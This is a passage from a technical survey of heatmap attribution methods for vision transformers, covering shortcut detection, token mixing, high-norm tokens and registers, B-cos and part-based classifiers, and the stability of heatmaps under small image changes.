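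In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues look for shortcuts that people can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. They rank image regions by their average heatmap scores across many images and compare the rankings from three models: the one under examination, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. If the first model's ranking resembles the sex classifier's more than the balanced model's does, the first model may be using the same cues as the sex classifier. Weakening the suspected regions in new images reduced the accuracy gap between groups, which supports this interpretation, although a region can contain both a shortcut and real signs of disease.

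### Plausible maps for wrong diagnoses

A heatmap can highlight relevant patches even when the prediction is wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three classifiers, including a Swin-B. When a classifier predicted the wrong disease, its map still tended to highlight abnormal regions that radiologists had marked. The overlap was 9.8% above the calculated chance level, a small but statistically clear difference. Swin-B's maps also highlighted the abnormality in 51.4% of the cases it missed, including every missed case of an enlarged heart.

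These maps may still be faithful. A classifier can use the right region and still confuse one disease with another, just as it can use the patches that show a bird and name the wrong species. A doctor therefore can't tell from the overlap whether the diagnosis is correct.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a ViT-B and a convolutional network on X-rays from one hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions per model there and at two other sites. They measured how strongly each Grad-CAM map concentrated on the chest, relative to the area the chest covers. They tested how well this measure separated correct alarms from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

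For ViT-B, the result was 0.524 at the training hospital and 0.536 and 0.522 at the other sites. The model's distance from its decision threshold, which needs no heatmap, reached 0.660 at the training hospital. Grad-CAM worked poorly on this ViT, but LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did no better, scoring between 0.470 and 0.544. Adding the Grad-CAM measure to the model's confidence could improve error detection by at most 0.011 at any site. Because the chest is a large region, this measure can detect when a model relies on a label in the corner, but not when it relies on the wrong part of the lung.

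## Is the evidence located where the heatmap points?

Even a heatmap that scores the right tokens can show the evidence in the wrong place. Grad-CAM on DeiT, for example, scores the tokens of a late layer and displays each score over the patch where that token began. By that layer, attention has moved information between tokens many times, so the token for a patch of sky may contain evidence from a bird elsewhere in the image.

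Suppose the bird's patch provides 2 points of evidence for the "bird" logit and a sky patch provides none. After several layers, the bird's token is 80% bird and 20% sky, and the sky's token is half bird and half sky. If the classifier adds up the evidence in both tokens, they contribute 1.6 and 1.0 points. The heatmap then places 38% of the evidence in the sky, although all of it came from the bird.

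*SAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on classifying medical images, warns for this reason that the position of an influential late-layer token doesn't necessarily identify the responsible part of the image. Arranging the tokens in a grid doesn't solve the problem. Wall and colleagues point out that the grid is only for display and doesn't imply that the model represents the image spatially. The size of the error depends on how much the tokens mix in trained models.

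### Most tokens keep the content of their own patch

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared tokens in ViT's final layer with the original patches at every position. The similarity measure is high when two sets of vectors group the same images together. Tokens away from the edge were most similar to the patch at their own position, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. Residual connections explain much of this. In the upper half of ViT-B/16, the part of a patch token that passed through unchanged was much larger than what each layer added.

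A token can be most similar to its own patch and still contain a lot of information from other patches. Tokens were also much less local in a ViT that classified from the average of its final tokens instead of from a class token. Swin also averages its final tokens, but it confines attention to windows for most of the network, so this result may not apply to it.

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct an image from a model's tokens. They then replaced a random 20% of ViT-B/16's patch tokens with noise before the first layer and reconstructed the image from the final tokens. In the reconstruction, the noise appeared only in the patches whose tokens they had replaced. In DETR, an object detector that starts with a convolutional network, noisy patches blended into their surroundings,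 so the test can detect mixing between patches.

DeiT III behaved like ViT. Swin-B's reconstructions stayed detailed for most of the network, but in the last two stages they lost fine detail and their outlines became distorted. Swin-B correctly classified 81% of the images reconstructed from its second stage, 66% of those from its third and 46% of those from its final 7×7 grid.

These experiments show that tokens retain the appearance of their own patch, but they don't show where the tokens' evidence for the class came from. A sky token could keep all of the sky's colours along with a few numbers that indicate "bird", and its patch would still look like plain sky in the reconstruction.

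### Background tokens can indicate the class too

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, looked for such numbers. They applied the model's own classifier, which normally reads only the class token, to every patch token in every layer. With E for the classifier's matrix and x_i for token i, this gives one score per class:

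$$p_i = E\,x_i$$

In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the correct class had the highest score in 60.73% of patch tokens. Tokens on the object indicated the class earlier and more strongly than background tokens, which supports reading the heatmap as showing where the evidence is. In deeper layers, however, many background tokens also indicated the class.

When Vilas and colleagues blocked all attention between patch tokens, the share fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Some of this drop may have occurred because the model had never worked under this restriction. Rathjens and colleagues found that a ViT fine-tuned without attention between patches still classified about 69% of ImageNet images correctly. A single patch evidently contains usable evidence, but an ordinary ViT's patch tokens depend heavily on attention to one another to turn that evidence into a class.

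Another experiment tested whether background tokens indicate the class because of the object or because of the background itself. With the whole image visible, 56.24% of background tokens did so. That fell to 38.68% when the researchers removed the object's tokens from the input, so roughly a third of the background's class information depended on the object. The rest may come from the background itself, such as water around a boat, although the gap left by the missing tokens could also reveal the object's outline. A late-layer heatmap gives a background token a high score whether its class information comes from the object or the background.

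A token can also hold class information that the model doesn't use. Vilas and colleagues trained separate classifiers to identify the class from each layer's tokens, and these often did well. But their accuracy on a token didn't predict how much removing that token would affect the model's accuracy.

### What happens in the last layer

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) found that tokens stay local until the last layer, which spreads information across all of them. In layer 5 of ViT-B/16, one component responded to gravel at almost every stony patch of a photograph but not at the lizard sitting on the stones. In the last layer, a component that responds to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image.

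They also applied the classifier to the final patch tokens, one position at a time. Averaged over positions, it classified 75.75% of images correctly, compared with 84.20% for the class token. They conclude that all final tokens contain roughly the same information, contrary to Raghu and colleagues. But the accuracy shows only that the tokens share information about the class. Rathjens and colleagues could reconstruct fine detail from ViT's final tokens, so each token probably keeps information about its own patch and adds a summary common to all of them.

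For DeiT, this favours computing Grad-CAM just before the last attention step, where the gradients are also still nonzero. Izadi and colleagues' choice to transplant tokens only in the first two thirds of the layers also suggests using an earlier point in the network.

### Bright spots in empty background

A few tokens in some large models lose information about their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced isolated bright spots in attention maps, often on plain background, to tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). In the largest version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, about 2% of tokens had a norm roughly ten times the usual. These tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly at patches that looked very similar to their neighbours.

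Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to find out what information individual tokens contained. These models identified the position of ordinary tokens in 41.7% of cases, but of high-norm tokens in only 22.8%. They also reconstructed patches less accurately from high-norm tokens. But on a dataset of aircraft, a classifier given one high-norm token reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. The researchers suggest that the vision transformer learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

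If the class token attends strongly to such a token, a bright spot there correctly shows the attention, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model found evidence for "bird" in that piece of sky.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed that the positions of high-norm tokens can be arbitrary. In OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward networks consistently caused the high norms. When the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero elsewhere, the high-norm token moved to that patch, and the class token's attention followed. They could also arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart.

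### Registers

Darcet and colleagues fix the problem by giving the model somewhere else to store this information. They add a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and train the model with them. Like the class token, registers correspond to no patch, and the model discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though the researchers normally used four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

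In DeiT III, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 84.7%. An algorithm that uses patch tokens to find objects improved from 11.7% to 27.1% on one set of photographs. With OpenCLIP, the same algorithm got slightly worse, from 38.8% to 37.1%, so cleaner tokens don't always help.

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and a heatmap of the new model doesn't explain the old one. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues therefore add one empty token to an already trained model and move the high norms into it by editing the neurons they had identified. This test-time register left DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy at 86.3% and gave attention maps about as clean as those from trained registers. Switching the neurons off instead lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the stored information. They also mention a method that suppresses the spots without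 retraining, by changing attention in the last layer.

SINDER, by contrast, requires some further training. According to *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), it attributes the spots to defects in the network's weights and repairs those defects by fine-tuning. Of the self-supervised models that paper compares, only DINOv2-L had test-time registers available. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues tested their registers on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but not on DeiT or Swin.

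Registers make the map cleaner, but they don't show which patches the stored information came from. A map of attention to the patches alone leaves out whatever the registers contribute to the class score, even though that contribution originally came from patches.

### Do DeiT and Swin have these tokens?

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the tests on more models, including small ones. It compares the 2% of tokens with the highest norms with the rest. The table gives the accuracy of predicting a token's position, the error in reconstructing its patch, and ImageNet accuracy from a single token. The models use different grids, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

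| Model | Position, ordinary / high-norm | Reconstruction error, ordinary / high-norm | Class, ordinary / high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DeiT III-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |

DeiT III shows the effect, even in small versions. Its high-norm tokens lose much of the information about their patch's appearance and indicate the class better than ordinary tokens do. Both this study and Darcet and colleagues' tested DeiT III rather than the original DeiT, so it is unclear how strongly the original is affected. If about 2% of its tokens were affected, that would be about four of 196, too few to contradict the evidence that most tokens are local.

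In Swin, high-norm tokens cluster on coherent parts of the image instead of appearing as isolated spots. They reconstruct their patches slightly better than other tokens and have only a small advantage in classification, so there is little reason to treat them as storage. Selecting the top 2% of tokens by norm also produces a "high-norm" group in every model, even if none of the norms are unusual.

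Baxevanakis and colleagues also found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention where the norm wasn't high, so a clean norm map doesn't guarantee a clean attention map.

### Filtering the attention map

Some methods clean the heatmap and leave the model as it is. Ayyar and colleagues, whose method rolls out each attention head separately, keep only unusually high values. With μ_h and σ_h for the mean and standard deviation of head h's rolled-out attention, the filter sets a threshold for each head:

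$$t_h = \mu_h + K\sigma_h$$

Values that reach the threshold become 1, and all others become 0, so a larger K keeps fewer values. The final map adds up the filtered heads, each weighted by its highest original value. The filter removes the faint, widespread attention that makes rollout maps look hazy. It also removes all differences among the values it keeps within a head.

On the Mexican buildings, the filter without class gradients improved rollout's deletion score from 0.345 to 0.323 and its insertion score from 0.848 to 0.867. The map's correlation with human gaze rose from 0.41 to 0.45. Each map took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.011 for rollout. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Ayyar and colleagues measured the gap between the results of removing the least important regions first and removing the most important first, where a larger gap is better. The filter scored 8.05 without class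 gradients and 8.33 with them, while AttnLRP scored 8.69 and ordinary rollout no more than 7.90.

The filter selects rare, strong values, including the bright spots of high-norm tokens. Suppose a head gives 20 bird patches a value of 3, four high-norm tokens a value of 20 and the other 172 patches a value of 1. With K = 1, the threshold is about 4.3, so the filter keeps the four high-norm tokens and deletes the bird. If those four tokens had a value of 1, the threshold would be about 1.8 and the filter would keep the bird. Ayyar and colleagues don't test this case, so it would be sensible to check a model for high-norm tokens before filtering its attention.

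### What enlarging the map adds

The last step before display is usually to enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses bilinear interpolation for this on ViT-B/16. Each cell covers 16×16 pixels in DeiT's grid and 32×32 pixels, or about 2% of the image, in Swin's final grid.

Bilinear interpolation places each score at the centre of its cell and changes it gradually towards the neighbouring centres. Between two centres with scores a and b, a fraction t of the way from one to the other, the displayed value is

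$$v = (1-t)\,a + t\,b$$

If the bird's head scores 1 and the sky next to it scores 0, the map shows 0.5 at their boundary and 0.25 a quarter of the way into the sky's cell, so part of the sky is highlighted even though its score is 0.

If one cell scores 1 and all the others score 0, the highlighted area in the enlarged map is four times the cell's area. Only 56% of the enlarged map's total lies inside the cell. An object that exactly filled the cell would therefore get an energy score of 56%, even though the original map's entire total was in that cell. A contour drawn at half the maximum is a rounded diamond, whatever the object's shape.

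A heatmap can look smooth without using any information from the photograph or the model. Ayyar and colleagues made such a map as a baseline by putting a 1 in the central cell of a 7×7 grid and zeros everywhere else, then enlarging the grid into a soft blob. It scored 1.26 in their ImageNet test, compared with 0.02 for a random map. One of the real methods scored only 1.31, but all the others scored at least 7.09.

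*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) attributes the poor Grad-CAM maps it obtained on vision transformers to both the weak link between late tokens and image locations and the enlargement of coarse scores. Showing the cells as plain squares would at least make the second problem visible. Unlike the grid pattern that DAVE averages out of pixel-level gradients, these squares show the map's real resolution.

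### Which claims about position hold up

Occlusion and token removal change the image at a known location, so they can provide evidence that the content there affects the class score, though the result depends on the baseline and on what else is visible. Rollout and relevance propagation are meant to trace information back to its original patch, so how accurately they locate the evidence depends on their rules for dividing that information.

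A map made from late tokens supports only the weaker claim that the class score depends on what the tokens at those positions contain. In DeiT, a large bright region on the bird is still reasonable evidence that the model used that part of the picture, because most tokens still mainly contain information from around their own patch. An isolated bright patch of sky is not reasonable evidence that the model used the sky, unless hiding the sky also lowers the score. Swin's final grid can support a claim about the bird's approximate location, but not about its outline. If the eye and the beak share a cell, neither model's patch map can show which of them mattered.

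## Can a classifier be built so that its heatmap is exact?

The methods so far estimate which patches a finished classifier used. Some researchers instead design a classifier whose class score is a sum of terms, one for each patch or part, so the heatmap can show those terms directly. Others train a model to rely on regions they have chosen, or to produce a heatmap that stays stable under small changes to the image. Only a sum of terms can make a heatmap exact, because a model trained to rely on the chosen regions can still have a wrong heatmap, and a stable heatmap can be consistently wrong.

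### B-cos transformers

B-cos networks keep a linear model's property that the inputs' contributions add up to the output, but let the weights depend on the image. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace most of a network's linear units with

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat w^\top x\,\cdot\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and B is a fixed number above 1. Take B = 2 and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). The input (3, 4) points in the same direction as ŵ, so the output is 5, the full length of the input. The input (5, 0) is just as long, but its cosine with ŵ is only 0.6. A linear unit would output 3, while the B-cos unit outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

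For any one image, the cosine is just a number, so the unit acts like a linear one with rescaled weights. The same is true of attention and layer normalisation, as in LibraGrad, provided that layer normalisation adds no learned constants. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives a single matrix for the image:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

A pixel's contribution to the "bird" logit is its value times its entry in the "bird" row of W(x). DAVE extracts a similar matrix from an ordinary transformer, but has to average out a grid pattern. Training a B-cos network makes the matrix itself easier to read, because a unit reaches its largest output only when its weights align with its input. Raising the correct class's logit therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

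In a B-cos ViT, the pixels' contributions don't quite add up to the logit, because the position vectors contribute too. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* avoids this by leaving out the position vectors and multiplying the attention weights by a learned table of preferences between positions.

The loss in accuracy depends on the model's size. With the same training, Böhle and colleagues' B-cos ViT-B reached 74.4% on ImageNet, 0.9 points less than an ordinary ViT-B, while the smallest B-cos model lost 10.3 points. In a 2×2 grid test, 74.6% of the positive mass in the B-cos ViT-B's own maps fell in the correct tile, compared with about 55% for Integrated Gradients on the same model and 25% for rollout.

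An exact map can still look wrong. Some of Böhle and colleagues' convolutional B-cos networks used the edges of the image as positive evidence for every class and the object to rule out the wrong ones, so their maps correctly highlighted the edges. The researchers changed the training targets instead of the maps, and the networks then used the object mainly as positive evidence.

### When an exact sum explains too little

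The matrix W(x) depends on the whole image, so hiding one patch can change the contributions of all the others. For example, giving the head and wing 0.4 each accounts exactly for the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in both bird classifiers, but doesn't predict how either classifier's output will change when the head is hidden.

If tokens have already exchanged information, as Swin's 49 final tokens have, a term may come from patches other than the one it is assigned to.

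*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) shows how arbitrary patch scores can become in a simplified mathematical model. There, patch n has the score

$$S_n = \log\Big(v + \frac{e_n}{\alpha}\Big) + \beta$$

where e_n is the patch's own evidence for the class, v is a total that includes it, and β is a constant. The number α has no effect on the class token's logits, so it doesn't change any prediction. Suppose the evidence is 3 for a bird patch and 1 for a sky patch, with v = 4 and β = 0. With α = 1, the bird scores 1.95 and the sky 1.61. With α = −2, the bird scores 0.92 and the sky 1.25. If α is very large, both score about 1.39. The same predictions can therefore come with a map that favours the bird, one that favours the sky, or one that is flat.

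### Keeping the parts apart

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, prevent this exchange by encoding each part of an object separately. They first tested how much the exchange matters to existing classifiers that explain their predictions through image regions. They ran each region through the trained transformer with all other patch tokens removed, then retrained the last layers under the same restriction.

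The table gives accuracy in per cent on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The last column is the rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it, measured on 200 images. IsoPartFormer is the researchers' own classifier.

| Classifier | Full attention | Isolated, same weights | Isolated and retrained | Claimed against actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 0.17 |
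| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 0.34 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 | not applicable | 91.9 | 0.94 |

PDiscoFormer's 0.34 was the best result among all the competitors.

IsoPartFormer uses features from DINOv2 to separate the object from the background and divide it into up to six parts, without part labels. Each part's patches pass through the transformer alone, with their positions shifted so that the part is at the centre. The average of the final patch tokens, f_k, is the part's description. To recover evidence that depends on two parts together, the last four of the 40 layers also process each of the 15 possible pairs, which gives a description f_uv. The logit of class c is then

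$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big) + \sum_{(u,v)}\frac{s'}{|E|}\big(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\big)$$

Here P and Q are learned prototypes for each class, w_k is the share of the object that part k covers, |E| is the number of pairs, and s and s′ are learned scales. A cosine is at most 1, so no term can be positive when the scales are positive. The explanation therefore takes each term's value for the predicted class and subtracts its average over the next three classes.

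Pair terms can represent interactions between parts, which a patch heatmap can't. The either-part classifier's score is 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.6, where the last term is for the head and wing as a pair. The both-parts classifier's score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6. The two explanations differ, and each gives its classifier's correct score in all four cases. IsoPartFormer's pair terms are harder to interpret because they can also include evidence that one part would provide alone.

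The best evidence that isolation matters comes from fine-tuning the same model with and without it. The correlation between claimed and actual effects was 0.90 with isolation but only 0.31 with full attention. Isolation isn't enough by itself, though. SOP also encodes its groups of features separately, but its correlation is 0.04. This may be because it selects new groups for every image, so removing one group could change the others.

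Isolation lowers IsoPartFormer's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on the three datasets where Tomczyk and colleagues compare it with full attention. Across 11 datasets, IsoPartFormer averages 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier part-based classifier. But it uses a much larger transformer, and a version the same size as that earlier classifier averages 93.0%. A B-cos ViT-B averages 83.2%.

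Each term doesn't depend strictly on its own patches, because its weight w_k is the part's share of the object's patches. If the head covers 20 of an object's 100 patches, its weight is 0.2, but if the object mask loses 20 patches elsewhere, the weight rises to 0.25. The features used to divide the object also come from a transformer with attention between patches, so a part's outline can depend on the rest of the image. The explanation gives only one score per part, so it doesn't show which patches within the head mattered.

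### Training the heatmap towards the object

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, keep the architecture and change what the model relies on. In one of their examples, a model classifies a lemon as a golf ball, apparently because of the grass behind it. They fine-tune ViT and DeiT models on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. With R for a heatmap computed from attention and gradients, and S for a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the training minimises

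$$2\,\text{MSE}\big(R\odot(1-S),\,0\big) + 0.3\,\text{MSE}\big(R\odot S,\,1\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term lowers scores on the background, and the second raises them on the object. The second has a small weight because a model should still be able to rely on particular features, such as a bird's head. Another loss makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts. Without a loss to preserve the predictions, the maps came to resemble the masks while accuracy collapsed. Improving a heatmap's appearance can therefore ruin the classifier.

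With human-made masks, average accuracy across seven models fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet but rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and by 5.0 on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. DeiT-B improved from 12.9% to 17.2% on ImageNet-A and from 31.4% to 35.9% on ObjectNet. Automatically generated masks worked about as well. Two earlier methods that penalise input gradients on the background brought DeiT-B to only about 15% on ImageNet-A.

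The gains under changed conditions suggest that the training changed how the models use evidence as well as their maps. As with the brain tumour classifiers, these gains don't show that the new maps are faithful, because the models may still use background information that the attribution method misses. Changing the background behind the same object and measuring the class score would test this directly.

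### Stable heatmaps

A very small change to an image can sometimes move a heatmap's highlights to another region. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, call a transformer faithful if its most important patches and its predictions stay nearly the same under all sufficiently small changes. With T_k for the set of the k highest-scored patches, they measure the overlap between two maps a and b as

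$$V_k(a,b) = \frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

If the top two patches change from head and wing to head and sky, the overlap is ½.

This definition measures stability. A map that always highlights the centre has an overlap of 1 but contains no information about the model. Conversely, if a small change makes a classifier switch from the head to the branch, a faithful map has to change too. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), who tried to reproduce the work, would therefore call a model that meets this definition robust instead of faithful (*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*).

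Hu and colleagues' method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones), and passes the result to the transformer. Repeating this and averaging the results smooths out the effect of small changes to the image. The heatmap describes the whole procedure, including the denoising, and may be unfaithful to the original transformer on the original image.

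Both studies altered images to mislead the model, changing each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 levels, and compared the heatmaps with object outlines. The table gives the mean IoU for ViT-B on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Hu and colleagues | Kurek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.62 | 0.52 |
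| Transformer Attribution with smoothing | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The reproduction confirmed that smoothing helps Transformer Attribution. On DeiT-B, the improvement was even larger, from 0.46 to 0.60. Deletion tests on 4,000 images showed the same general trends as the original study. But smoothing lowered raw attention's IoU on DeiT-B from 0.44 to 0.38.

Kurek and colleagues couldn't reproduce most of the scores for the unsmoothed methods. They also noticed that in nearly every column of the original results, each unsmoothed method scores exactly 0.02 more than the one before it, and Swin always scores exactly 0.02 more than ViT. Only two of the 144 numbers break the pattern. Separate measurements are rarely this regular, so the original table is weak evidence of how the methods compare. The original researchers told Kurek and colleagues that newer code existed but didn't provide it. The replication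 didn't cover Swin or the two other datasets, so those results remain unconfirmed.

They also couldn't verify the two main theorems as stated. One needed only a strict inequality. The other gives the amount of noise that guarantees stability, and they replaced its proof. Their corrected version of that theorem seems to contain a mistake, because it sets an upper limit on the noise, but their proof requires the noise to exceed a minimum.

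Hu and colleagues call the method fast because denoising takes about 0.32 seconds per image, but they suggest repeating it many times, for example 100,000. At that speed, 100,000 repetitions would take almost nine hours per image. Kurek and colleagues used only two repetitions in their main tests, and producing and scoring the Transformer Attribution maps for 4,276 images still took about ten hours instead of one.
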